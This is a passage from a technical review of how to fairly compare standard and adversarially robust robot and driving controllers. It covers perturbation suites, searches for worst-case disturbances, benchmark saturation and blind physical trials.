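| Pendulum on a cart | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Two-legged walker | 5,418 | 5,854 |

Robust training therefore did almost no harm here, and it helped on two of the five bodies. The results under disturbance are given as graphs, and RARL generally performed better in them. One test used a newly trained adversary that applied the same kind of forces as in training, which favours RARL. Other tests changed the body's mass or its friction with the ground, which neither method had trained on. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers per task with different seeds, far more than most later studies, so a lucky training run is unlikely to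 explain the results.

Later work found the benefit less dependable. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, illustrate the problem with the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary supplies wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops or turns. In their experiments, training against a single adversary did not consistently make controllers more robust to changed dynamics, and new adversaries could easily defeat the resulting controllers. Drawing the adversary for each rollout from a group improved robustness on every robot they tried. It did about as well as domain randomisation, which needs no adversary but requires someone to choose the range of conditions. Their adversary altered the controller's commands instead of pushing on the robot's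 body as in RARL, so the study is not a direct repeat of that work.

Vinitsky and colleagues' procedure is a good model for other comparisons. They chose the settings on a set of validation tasks with altered mass and friction. Developers normally pick the settings with the highest reward, but a high reward against an adversary may only mean that the adversary is weak. Vinitsky and colleagues then trained ten seeds with the chosen settings and tested them on eight further tasks. They also trained the domain-randomisation baseline directly on the validation range, which made it harder to beat.

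### Robust learners that fail when the picture gets brighter

Some of the strongest criticism of adversarial training in a closed loop comes from work on Atari games. Ezgi Korkmaz argued in a 2024 workshop paper, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning is Neither Robust Nor Safe*, that ordinary reinforcement learners can be more robust than adversarially trained ones. The paper summarises earlier studies and takes its main comparison from *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023).

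That study compares ordinary game-playing networks with networks trained by two methods, SA-DDQN and RADIAL, which penalise a network if a small change to the image could alter its choice of action. Korkmaz measured how much of its score each network lost, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (a fall to the game's minimum). Slightly brightening the whole picture, by adding between 3.1 and 20 to each pixel value, made an adversarially trained network lose nearly its entire score but had almost no effect on the ordinary one.

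Korkmaz attributes this to the scale of the patterns involved. Computed attacks mostly add fine detail to an image, while a change in brightness affects broad areas, and a network trained to resist the first may become more sensitive to the second. The result for blur, which removes fine detail, fits this explanation well for SA-DDQN. In the game BankHeist, blur reduced the ordinary network's score by 98% but the SA-DDQN network's by less than 1%. But the RADIAL network's score fell as much as the ordinary network's, so the explanation does not cover every method.

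Under most of the other disturbances at these strengths, all three networks lost nearly their whole score, so those tests can't rank them. Korkmaz had chosen the strengths for their effect on ordinary networks. The losses are also relative to each network's own undisturbed score, so they don't show which network played best.

The 2024 paper also tests an adversarially trained network against attacks computed on an ordinary one. These attacks reduced the adversarially trained network's score by 100% in Pong, 76% in BankHeist and 40% in RoadRunner, while random noise reduced it by at most 6%. Korkmaz does not give the size of the attacks, so they may have been larger than those the network was trained to withstand. Together, the experiments support the claim that adversarial training can make a learner more fragile to ordinary changes. They don't support the title's sweeping claim, and none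 of them used a robot.

Lechner and colleagues rescaled every driving image to the same average and spread, which cancels any uniform change in brightness or contrast. Their networks must therefore have failed in autumn and at night for another reason, perhaps because of different colours or uneven light. The same rescaling might have protected the Atari networks from the brighter picture, without any robust training.

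### Vision-language-action models

The case for robust training is stronger in recent work on robot arms. *RobustVLA* (2025) and *STRONG-VLA* (2026) both start from existing vision-language-action models and use LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks.

RobustVLA trains π0, the predecessor of π0.5, with worst-case noise added to the demonstrated actions. It also alters the camera images and instructions while requiring the same action. At each step, an algorithm selects a type of alteration, favouring those that raise the loss most. Without disturbance, the original π0 succeeded in 96.0% of rollouts and the robust version in 95.5%. Averaged over 17 types of disturbance, the original succeeded in 62.6% and the robust version in 76.6%.

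The robust version thus recovered 42% of the success rate that π0 had lost under the disturbances, while its success rate under nominal conditions was half a percentage point lower. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) describes a much larger loss as typical of adversarial fine-tuning, which gives up 5 to 15% of clean accuracy to recover 10 to 50% of the lost robustness.

However, most of the disturbances in the test resembled those in training. Two of the 17, random image noise and dead pixels, account for almost half of the total gain. According to the paper, the model had not trained with an external force on the arm, and success under that disturbance rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%.

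The experiments that remove parts of the method test unseen disturbances better. One version was trained only with noise on the actions, so every altered image was new to it. It averaged 62.0% over the six types of image disturbance, against 62.6% for the original π0. It did much better than the original with dead pixels but worse when the image was rotated or shifted. Another version, trained only with altered inputs, averaged 48.5% under action noise, four points above the original. The paper concludes that robustness in one kind of input or output can benefit others, but these averages suggest that the benefit is small and uneven.

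When the team trained π0 with domain randomisation, using randomly chosen alterations of the same inputs, it averaged 61.8% under disturbance, slightly less than with no robust training. Including altered data was therefore not enough by itself. However, the figures for the original model come from a publicly released checkpoint, while the team trained the robust model itself, using more computation per training step. These differences in training could account for some of the gap between the two models.

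STRONG-VLA trains in two stages. The model first practises with disturbed instructions and images of increasing difficulty, then trains on undisturbed data to recover its precision. The team held back some disturbances for testing, so seen and unseen ones can be compared. The table gives success rates before and after this training, averaged over the types in each group:

| Model | Nominal | Instructions, seen types | Instructions, unseen types | Images, seen types | Images, unseen types |
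|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 70.3% → 69.3% | 47.1% → 68.1% | 44.9% → 55.8% | 47.0% → 51.3% | 68.6% → 68.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.5% → 95.8% | 52.9% → 89.4% | 55.8% → 82.2% | 92.8% → 95.0% | 95.6% → 95.0% |
| π0 | 89.8% → 92.5% | 55.1% → 89.0% | 51.4% → 61.5% | 84.7% → 91.0% | 91.4% → 92.0% |

The training made all three models more robust to unseen disturbances in the instructions, though less so than to seen ones. For example, when instructions included irrelevant descriptions of the room, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was 2% before the training and 70% after it.

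The tests with unseen image disturbances are hardly informative, because the disturbances barely affected the original models. OpenVLA succeeded in 68.6% of rollouts with them and 70.3% without, and π0 did slightly better with them than without, so there was almost nothing to gain. *STRONG-VLA* attributes the lack of improvement to the difficulty of generalising to new visual disturbances, but these weren't very new. All four were types of image noise that varied over time, and the training had included noise of the same four types.

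The team also trained OpenVLA in a single stage on a mix of disturbed and undisturbed data. This raised success under the seen instruction disturbances to 65.6%, a gain of 18 points, compared with 21 for the full method. Most of the benefit came from training on disturbed data, and only a little from using two stages. The comparison lacks a control given the same amount of extra training on undisturbed data. Such a control would be useful because π0 improved by almost three points under nominal conditions, which suggests that further training may help by itself.

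The baseline's results also differ between the two papers. On the same benchmark, the original π0 has a nominal success rate of 96.0% in one and 89.8% in the other. With random noise in the image, it succeeds in 51.4% of rollouts in one and 91.8% in the other. The strength of the noise probably explains most of this difference.

STRONG-VLA's direct comparison with RobustVLA has a related problem. Its figures for RobustVLA and the original models match those in the *RobustVLA* paper to the last digit, so the team probably copied them instead of repeating the tests. If so, the two methods may have started from different checkpoints. Even so, the gap under heavy image noise is striking. OpenVLA succeeded in 60.9% of rollouts after RobustVLA's training and in 1.0% after STRONG-VLA's, which had included only milder noise. Training on a weak disturbance may give no protection against a strong one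 of the same type.

Newer results broadly agree with these two papers. *PerturBot* (2026) reports 42% success for ordinary fine-tuning of π0.5 and 52% to 68% when various kinds of perturbed training are added. Each figure is uncertain by about 14 points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

In each of these studies, the two kinds of controller differ in some way besides the robust training. A fair comparison has to remove those differences or measure them.

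| Study | Amount of training | Training seeds | Test disturbances absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lechner and colleagues, driving | equal | no repeats reported | autumn, night |
| Lechner and colleagues, laser | 20 passes through the data against 2,000 | 5 | none |
| Pinto and colleagues | equal number of iterations | 50 | mass, friction |
| *RobustVLA* | more computation for the robust model | one result per model | external force |
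| *STRONG-VLA* | extra training for the robust model | one result per model | some instructions and image noise |

The standard and robust controllers should learn from the same demonstrations, start from the same checkpoint and receive equal computing time. If robust training needs additional steps, the standard controller should train for the same number of extra steps on undisturbed data. Researchers can then add the best standard controller of any design as a second baseline, to help readers choose which controller to install.

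Tuning is harder to equalise because papers rarely describe all of it. If a team tries twenty settings of its own method and only one of the standard method, its own method is more likely to score well by chance. Settings that suit one method may also harm the other. In the laser experiment, a smoother activation function reduced the accuracy of the basic standard network from 83.2% to 73.3%, and that of the networks at the two milder safety levels to just over 50%. Researchers should therefore give each method the same number of trial runs, and should choose its settings on validation disturbances that do not appear in the final test, as Vinitsky and colleagues did.

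Several seeds per method are necessary even when rollouts are plentiful. This is easy to overlook in simulation because thousands of rollouts look like a lot of evidence.

The final test must use disturbances that neither method trained on, and these should differ in kind from the training disturbances. Flickering noise, for example, is too similar to steady noise. Researchers can make the test stricter by dividing the disturbances into families, such as noise, camera position, lighting and pushes, and training the robust controller several times, leaving out a different family each time. Its score on the omitted family then shows how well its robustness carries over to new kinds of disturbance. Researchers should check beforehand that each disturbance harms the standard controller, because otherwise robust training has no loss to repair. They should still report results on the trained disturbances,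 since a developer who knows that a camera will get dirty has good reason to train for it.

These results need to be reported alongside nominal success rates. On *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark of disturbances for vision-language-action models, AVA-VLA had a higher success rate than CogACT under nominal conditions (95% to 94%) but a lower one under disturbance (50% to 58%).

A team could train four versions of one model, using extra standard training, random disturbances, adversarial training, and adversarial training with one family left out. With five seeds per version and 200 rollouts per seed in each of the nominal, familiar and unfamiliar conditions, this comes to 12,000 rollouts. The driving experiment by Lechner and colleagues used roughly 20,000.

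## Perturbation suites and searches for the worst case

Even 12,000 rollouts can give misleading results if testers choose the wrong disturbances. They can build a perturbation suite, a fixed set of scenarios that each change one factor of an ordinary scenario, such as the lighting. Every controller then faces the same changes. Alternatively, testers can run a search, in which an algorithm looks for a disturbance that makes a particular controller fail.

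### One factor at a time

Many vision-language-action models now succeed almost every time on the simulated LIBERO tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models that averaged 91% on the original tasks, then changed seven factors one at a time. The table gives the drop in success rate in percentage points.

| Factor | What changes | Average of ten models | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
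|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | distance, position and angle of the camera facing the scene | 62 | 37 | 78 |
| Robot's starting state | joint angles at the start | 60 | 60 | 88 |
| Sensor noise | blur, fog, distortion as if through textured glass | 40 | 20 | 15 |
| Object layout | extra objects, or the target in a new place | 30 | 20 | 24 |
| Lighting | colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 30 | 11 | 15 |
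| Instruction | wording | 25 | 16 | 33 |
| Background | textures of walls, floor and table | 23 | 5 | 16 |

A new starting pose reduced π0's success rate from 94% to 7%. This fits the theory of behaviour cloning if the demonstrations all begin from similar poses.

The order of the factors depends on how strongly the testers changed each one. Fei and colleagues call their changes modest, but they moved the camera up to twice as far away or swung it up to 75 degrees around the scene. These camera changes share no common unit with a redder lamp or a brick wall, so comparing two controllers on the same factor is safer than comparing two factors. A developer would do best to take the ranges from the robot's future workplace, for example by measuring how far a camera mount slips in a month.

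A robot's cameras also affect the results. The camera test moved only the camera facing the scene, so models with a second camera on the robot's wrist kept one undisturbed view. OpenVLA-OFT, which has both, still succeeded in 60% of rollouts, while a version without the wrist camera succeeded in 17%. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the scene camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts. A comparison of standard and robust training therefore needs the same cameras on both sides, because the effect of a wrist camera could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the training.

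Changing one factor at a time helps to locate a weakness but misses the effect of combinations. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate without any change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. If each change removed the same share of successes whether or not the other was present, then

$$s_{11} = \frac{s_{10}\, s_{01}}{s_{00}}.$$

OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97% of rollouts under unchanged conditions, 60% with a moved camera and 77% with sensor noise, so the formula predicts about 47% with both. Fei and colleagues tested this model on pairs of changes and found that it consistently did worse than such predictions. In a real room, where the light, the camera and the objects may all differ from the training data, a controller will probably do worse than its single-factor scores suggest.

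### Models that ignore the instruction

Rewording the instruction reduced performance less than most other changes, although some of the new wordings were odd, such as "the flat surface used for holding food" for a plate. A small drop could mean that the model can interpret paraphrases, or that it hardly uses the instruction.

Fei and colleagues ran two further tests. In the first, they left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about as often as before on LIBERO's object suite, a group of tasks that involve picking up different groceries, and its success fell substantially only on long tasks with several steps. In the second, they replaced an instruction to pick up the alphabet soup with one to pick up the tomato sauce, which was in the same scene, and success dropped almost to zero.

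In the rollouts behind the second result, the arm usually carried out the original task. In one case the instruction named the butter and the arm picked up the soup. This is evidence against the explanation that the model understood the new instruction but couldn't grasp the new object. The model had apparently learned which movement goes with which scene. If a scene always comes with the same task in training, the model can ignore the instruction without performing any worse there.

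*Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of rewording instructions on newer models depends heavily on the tasks. On the object suite, rewording reduced the success rate of π0.5 by 10 percentage points and that of another model, VLANeXt, by 16. On the goal suite, where all tasks share one scene and only the instruction differs, the drops were 29 and 48 points. Neither model can do the goal suite without using the instruction, so the larger drops may partly reflect their use of it.

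Most perturbation tests change something that should not affect the robot's actions, so a controller that ignores the changed input will always pass. Each test therefore needs a counterpart in which the right action does change, like the paired scenarios for the carrier robot. In the object-layout tests, for example, adding objects did little harm to five of the models, but moving the target object did a lot, which suggests that they had partly learned where to reach rather than what to reach for.

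### Success with a different motion

A success rate also leaves out how the robot completed the task. Higham and colleagues describe a rollout in which π0.5 dropped a bowl, picked it up again and put it on the plate. LIBERO counts this as a success, the same as a smooth run.

A study published in October 2026 ran three models on the LIBERO-Plus scenarios and measured the motion in successful rollouts only. The measures included duration, how much the gripper opened and closed, and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. High jerk stresses the arm and wears it out faster. For each task, the study compared the average under a perturbation with the average under ordinary conditions, then took the median change over the ten tasks in a suite.

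Two models with almost the same success rate could move very differently. With a moved camera on the suite that tests spatial instructions, the results were:

| Model | Success rate | Duration | Jerk | Gripper movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 69.7% | +22.5% | +24.1% | +37.8% |
| VLANeXt | 68.0% | +4.2% | +3.2% | +2.5% |

Across all 63 combinations of model, suite and perturbation, larger drops in success tended to come with larger changes in these measures, but the correlations were only 0.40 to 0.56. The distance the arm travelled was not clearly related to success.

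The study leaves out failed rollouts, so its results don't establish that VLANeXt is more robust than π0.5. A model that fails whenever it misses a grasp will have only clean successes, while one that misses equally often but tries again will have longer, jerkier successes with more gripper movement. Part of π0.5's apparent deterioration could therefore be successful recovery from missed grasps. Higham and colleagues mention a similar effect as a possible reason why some perturbations made successful runs more alike. Counting missed grasps in all rollouts, including the failed ones, would distinguish this effect from a real difference in robustness. Whether a second attempt is acceptable depends on the job, since dropping a plastic bowl matters less than dropping a glass.

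### Driving models that cannot turn

In driving, a narrow set of fixed scenarios has exposed a failure that general scores did not show. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., November 2026) collected 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recorded drives. It tested six published models, four of which have scores on NAVSIM, the benchmark that judges four-second plans made from recorded scenes. On NAVSIM's own turns, 86% to 95% of these four models' plans succeeded. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, they passed 9% to 68% of the turns, depending on the model and simulator.

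| Model | NAVSIM score (version 2) | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

On AlpaSim, the ranking of the four models by turns passed is the exact reverse of their ranking by NAVSIM score. This reversal is weak evidence, because it would happen by chance one time in 24 and garage's developers had also reported results on AlpaSim. The models' NAVSIM scores are also within about three points of each other, which makes that ranking less reliable. The low pass rates are much stronger evidence. They are compatible with the strong rank correlation that Wang and colleagues found between NAVSIM and closed-loop driving in another simulator, because all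 the models can be bad at turning however they rank.

Gao and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one factor at a time. They ran every HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different starts. On between a quarter and two fifths of the turns, most models passed from some starts and failed from others. By ten metres before the junction, the cars had corrected the initial differences in heading and speed. The passing and failing drives separated inside the junction, where small errors in heading grew. In the one-number model of a closed loop, this corresponds to a multiplier below 1 on the approach and above 1 in the turn.

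To test this, they rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered turns that a model normally passed. The rotation made 22 of 88 turns fail, counting only the direction that each of the three models handled worse. Shifting the car 5 centimetres sideways made only 1 of 176 runs fail. They also corrected the plans in 71 failed turns by the car's heading error, usually less than 2 degrees, and 36 of the turns then succeeded. The same correction in a random direction made 3 succeed. These controls are convincing evidence that heading errors cause failures, at least in the turns they selected. The eight starts are useful for other suites too, because a controller that passes from a scenario's only starting position can fail from one half a metre away.

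Collision tests have produced even worse results. Gao and colleagues cite a study that used scenarios in the style of Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme. In each scenario, a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle threatens a collision. Two older driving models, UniAD and VAD, collided in 89% and 93% of runs respectively. Gao and colleagues also cite a study of 28 kinds of dangerous event, in which the best of 20 learned controllers succeeded in 62% of cases and a planner with hand-written rules succeeded in 81%.

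### How a fixed suite wears out

The same scenarios become less informative as models improve. Three of the ten models that Fei and colleagues tested scored between 97% and 98% on the original LIBERO, so the benchmark could no longer separate them. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to LIBERO's use of nearly identical scenes for training and testing. LIBERO-Plus was meant to be harder, and in 2025 the best existing model scored 69.6% on it. In 2026, Higham and colleagues cited published scores of 83.9% for VLANeXt and 85.7% for π0.5.

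Some of this progress may come from training for the suite. Fei and colleagues themselves fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with changes similar to the test's, which raised its score from 67.9% to 79.5%. They describe the result as robustness to unseen variations, but the training camera angles were only 5 degrees from the test angles, and success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Changed starting poses were the one factor missing entirely from the training data, and success with them rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. This smaller gain is a better guide to how the model would handle something new.

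Developers can also fit a model to a suite without training on it. VLANeXt's developers tried many designs and kept the recipe with the highest success on LIBERO-Plus. Higham and colleagues tested a VLANeXt model trained on all four LIBERO suites together, and it averaged 77% over the suites, below the published 83.9%. In the same tests, π0.5 came within a point of its published score. The difference in training may explain VLANeXt's lower result, but a recipe chosen for its score on one suite would also tend to do worse under slightly different conditions. The *LaWanle* study found a similar pattern in driving. Five of its models had each been trained, or had results reported by their developers, on one of the three simulators. They passed 64% of the turns on the simulator their developers had used and 36% on the other two.

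Gao and colleagues also found that a model can improve on a perturbation test without improving at ordinary driving. They trained their own model on recoveries from the kind of heading error that had caused failures. It then recovered from 23 of 27 deliberate deviations, compared with 14 for a control trained for equally long without the new data. A suite made up of those 27 deviations would have shown a large gain in robustness, but on ordinary turns the model did no better than the control in any of the three simulators.

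The way testers select scenarios can favour later models. To build LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 altered tasks and removed those that all or most of their reference models solved. Suppose a reference controller fails 20 of 100 tasks, and the testers keep those 20 and 20 of the 80 it solved. It scores 50% on the selected tasks, while an equally good controller that fails a different random fifth of the original tasks scores about 80%. The effect is probably smaller in LIBERO-Plus, which kept 72% of its candidate tasks and used several reference models, but part of any improvement over those models still comes from the selection.

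### RoboDojo and the mix of tasks

Making a suite much harder prevents saturation but can make weak controllers difficult to rank. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* argues that a robot benchmark has to be hard, but not too hard. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 30 controllers on 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. In July 2026 the best controller succeeded in 8.8% of rollouts, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, as human experts steering the simulated arms succeeded in 76%. OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeds in 97% of rollouts on LIBERO, had the lowest average score. Thirteen controllers were below 1%, so their results give little information about how they rank.

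RoboDojo divides its tasks into five groups: generalisation, precision, long tasks, memory, and open tasks with goals that were absent from training. The overall score, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, is the average of the five group scores. There are 12 generalisation tasks but only 6 memory tasks, so each memory task counts twice as much as each generalisation task. This affects first place:

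| Way of averaging | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | Spatial Forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Five groups, equal weight | 13.07 | 12.38 |
| All 42 tasks, equal weight | 12.93 | 12.88 |
| Four groups, without memory | 12.99 | 14.12 |

Hy-Embodied leads Spatial Forcing because it is much better at the memory tasks. Weighting every task equally makes the two almost level, and leaving out the memory group puts Spatial Forcing first. All three calculations are defensible, so the July results do not show that either controller is better in general.

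The choice of conditions matters even more. For the generalisation tasks, half of the rollouts used standard scenes and half used random backgrounds, lighting, objects and clutter. Hy-Embodied scored highest in the standard scenes (21.98) but only seventh highest in the random ones (1.57). Spatial Forcing kept more of its score, falling from 21.25 to 6.98. A single average over both kinds of scene would not show this reversal.

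OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as a general-purpose model for work such as programming and operating a computer, not as a robot controller. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that it was briefly first on RoboDojo, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5. According to a later Understanding Robots article, Astra did very well on tasks that needed knowledge or reasoning, such as arranging number tiles into the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. The specialised models had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The article says that a couple more tasks of the kind Astra was bad at might have put another model first.

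The July scores show how easily this can happen. No specialised controller scored more than 2 on the open tasks, where the human experts scored 85. A system that scored 66 on the open tasks and zero on everything else would have averaged 13.2 and beaten all 30 controllers. Astra also has to pause for seconds at a time to compute its next command, which makes it too slow for most robot work but need not lower its score in a simulator that waits. RoboDojo's organisers have since separated systems like Astra from specialised robot models on the leaderboard, which makes the comparison more even, but the mix of tasks still affects the order within each list.

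The organisers publish the layouts they use for the main ranking and also check each official entry on hidden layouts. The hidden layouts can reveal that developers have tuned a controller to particular object positions, but they offer less protection against tuning to the 42 tasks. Yang and colleagues propose replacing tasks faster than developers can adapt to them. In their system, RoboLab, a language model suggests a new scene and a physics simulation checks that the objects stay where they are. On RoboLab's first 120 tasks, which people selected by hand, π0.5 succeeded in 28% of rollouts. However, scores on old and new tasks are not comparable unless testers also run every controller on some of the old scenarios.

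### Searching for the fall

Fresh scenarios can still miss a weakness, because nobody designed them with a particular controller in mind. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared random disturbances with disturbances found by search, using controllers for a four-legged robot. They first simulated a simple controller that could not see the ground. They pushed the robot in four ways based on earlier studies, such as applying a constant force or a new random push every two seconds. In 1,000 trials, none of these made it fall. They then trained a second network to choose the pushes from moment to moment, rewarding it for making the robot fall. Within the same limit on force, this network made the robot fall every time.

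Random tests can miss such failures because the timing has to be right. If a fall requires ten pushes in a row, each within the right quarter of all directions, random pushes would produce it about once in a million attempts. A network that receives measurements of the robot's lean can use them to choose the direction of each push.

Human testers did only slightly better than the random tests. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to make the simulated robot fall, using joysticks to push and steer it, and three succeeded. The search network, slowed to a rate a person could match, needed 1.4 seconds on average.

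The team also tested a much stronger controller, which had been part of a winning entry in an underground robot competition and rarely failed in the field. Small errors in the robot's estimate of its own orientation, combined with changing speed commands, made the robot lose its balance on flat ground, first in simulation and then in reality. In simulation, no single type of disturbance within the test's limits made it lose its balance, but every combination of two or more did. Fei and colleagues' results on pairs of changes are consistent with this. The controller would have passed every test in a suite that changes one factor at a time.

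Shi and colleagues made the stronger controller more robust by continuing its training in simulation, with disturbances found by the search in 5% of the rollouts and random ones in the rest. A new search within the same limits then found no disturbance that made the robot fall, and the controller also withstood stronger disturbances than it had before. Its average error in following speed commands on four kinds of terrain changed by less than 0.01 metres a second, so there was no sign of the drop in ordinary performance that adversarial training on images often causes.

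However, one round of retraining may fix only one weakness. In another experiment, the team trained the simple controller with random pushes from the front and back but not from the side. The first search found that pushes from one side made it fall. After retraining, it resisted those pushes, but a second search found that it was still weak against pushes from the other side. It resisted both after a second round of retraining. If the team had retested only the failures from the first search, the controller would have looked repaired after the first round.

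Finding a failure by search shows that it can happen, but not how likely it is. Shi and colleagues kept the disturbances realistic in size and limited how fast they could change. The orientation errors, for example, were about as large as the biggest ones they had measured on the real robot. But real sensor errors are not timed to make the robot fall, as the searched ones are. Random tests are better suited to estimating how often a robot will fall at work, provided that their disturbances resemble those at the workplace. The search is more relevant when a single fall would have very serious consequences, or when someone might cause one on purpose.

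### A different test for each controller

Searching for failures separately for each controller finds more of them but makes the controllers harder to compare. One possible measure is the smallest disturbance that makes a controller fail. Shi and colleagues used it to compare three controllers, reducing the permitted force until each one stayed up. The controller trained without random pushes fell most easily, the one trained with them was sturdier, and the one retrained on failures found by the search was the sturdiest.

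The measure depends on the quality of the search. If $r(c)$ is the smallest disturbance that can bring down controller $c$, and $\hat r(c)$ is the smallest one that the search found, then

$$\hat r(c) \ge r(c).$$

Suppose controller A can fall at 50 newtons and controller B at 40. If the lowest force at which the search finds a fall is 55 newtons for A and 70 for B, B looks sturdier although it is weaker. Robust training could produce this result if it made failures harder for a particular search algorithm to find without removing them.

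Weak searches are easy to build by accident. In one variant, Shi and colleagues rewarded the search network for lowering the walking controller's own reward, much as Pinto and colleagues did in their adversarial training. The network learned to make the robot walk badly but not to make it fall. A tester who had tried only this variant would have concluded that the controller was safe. A search that finds no failures is therefore hard to interpret unless the same search has found failures in another controller of similar quality.

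Testing every controller on the failures found for one of them would be unfair, even though the test would be identical for all. Zhang and colleagues' adversarial patches, for example, did much more harm to the protected arm controller when the team designed them for that controller. With a walking robot, the legs will also be in different positions under another controller when each recorded push arrives, so a sequence of pushes that made one controller fail may be harmless to another.

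Shi and colleagues add that a fair comparison of training methods would require evidence that each controller is the best its method can produce. A more practical standard is to give each method equal tuning and several training seeds.

### Turning found failures into fixed scenarios

Testers can combine the two approaches by running the test in rounds. Take a comparison of standard training, domain randomisation and adversarial training, with several seeds of each:

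1. Run every controller on the same fixed suite. It contains nominal scenarios, changes to one factor at several strengths, some pairs of changes, and counterparts in which the right action is different. Each scenario has several nearby starting positions.
2. Search for failures of every controller, with the same limits on the disturbances, the same computing time and several independent attempts. Report the smallest disturbance found and the share of attempts that succeeded.
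3. Check the failures by repeating them, and discard any that depend on a fault in the simulator. Group the rest by type, so that twenty versions of the same sideways push do not count as twenty weaknesses.
4. Take the same number of failures from each training method, say ten, and add these 30 scenarios to the fixed suite for the next round. Keep some of them hidden from developers.

The new scenarios should not count in the round that produced them, because each controller has by definition already failed its own. In the next round, developers bring newly trained controllers, and all of them face the same 30 scenarios. These should include equal numbers from each of the three training methods, because new controllers probably share some weaknesses with older ones trained the same way. If most of the scenarios came from standard controllers, new standard controllers would be at a disadvantage.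 Publishing results separately for each source would show whether this is happening.

The scenarios also have to be possible to pass. For a robot arm, a human operator can check this by attempting them by remote control, as in RoboDojo. Nobody can balance a four-legged robot that way, so testers can instead include each disturbance at several strengths, starting below the level that caused the fall. To keep scores comparable over the years, they should leave part of the original suite unchanged, even after most controllers pass it, and publish the results for each group of scenarios next to any average.

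The search has to be repeated in every round with newly trained search networks, because developers will train on the published failures. They should do so, since this made the four-legged robot sturdier. But after its first retraining, the simple controller would have passed every scenario from the first search and still fallen when pushed from the other side.

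## Blind and shared trials on real robots

A simulator can restore a starting state exactly, but on a real robot, small differences in layout or lighting, or an evaluator's hope that one controller will win, can affect the results as much as the training method does.

### Keeping a physical scenario the same

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) set out a procedure for limiting such differences, based on their tests at the Toyota Research Institute. It begins with a written definition of success. Three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two thought the robot had failed, and one thought it had succeeded. A criterion that required the robot to put the cup back without tipping it over would have settled the disagreement. They recommend that the person who designed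 the behaviour write the criterion and somebody else apply it, because this makes gaps in the wording easier to notice.

Testers then match the starting states across trials. They can lay a photograph of the intended layout over the live camera image and move the objects until they line up with the photograph, or they can mark positions on the table. They alternate between the controllers in a single session, so that a change in daylight affects each about equally. The evaluator does not know which controller is running. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also advise against using the people who recorded the demonstrations as evaluators, because they know how to arrange a scene so that the robot does well.

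A comparison of standard and robust training also has to expose the controllers to the same disturbances. Testers should keep the lamp's position and setting fixed for tests in dim light, and they need a device that delivers the same force each time for tests with a shove. The evaluator will notice the disturbance but can still be kept from knowing which controller is being tested.

An experiment with two robot arms that fold a T-shirt shows how much the starting state can affect the results. Controller A succeeded in 72% of rollouts and controller B in 80%, with five rollouts each from five starting states. Both controllers succeeded every time from three of those states, so A succeeded in 3 of 10 rollouts from the other two and B in 5 of 10. If the team had happened to test A only from the three easy states and B only from the two hard ones, A would have scored 100% and B 50%, even though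 B did better overall.

After the laboratory was reorganised, the team ran A again from four of the five starting states. A had succeeded in 13 of 20 earlier rollouts from these states, including every rollout from two of them, but now it failed in all eight. The controller evidently depended on more than the objects on the table, which the team had matched. Without matched starting states, the team might have blamed the failures on a difficult layout.

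If a team tests a standard controller before such a change in the room and a robust one after it, any effect of the change will look like an effect of the training. The report of the eight new rollouts after the reorganisation covers only A. Running B as well would have shown whether the two controllers were equally sensitive to whatever had changed.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend recording intermediate steps as well as overall success. In a pancake task, one controller succeeded in only 4 of 23 attempts, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. It struggled to lift the pancake afterwards. The evaluators also recorded whether the robot had collided with anything, which a success rate leaves out.

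For some criteria, sensors can replace the evaluator. In a task that involved pushing a bowl, the team wanted the arm to stay clear of the table, so they wrote a rule that software could check:

$$\Box\big((\text{contact} > 100) \rightarrow (z > 0.25)\big).$$

The box means "at all times", and $z$ is the height of the end of the arm. Whenever the contact sensor reads more than 100, the height must exceed 0.25. An arm that never touches the bowl also satisfies this rule, so testers need a second rule that requires contact.

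### Toyota's 1,800 trials

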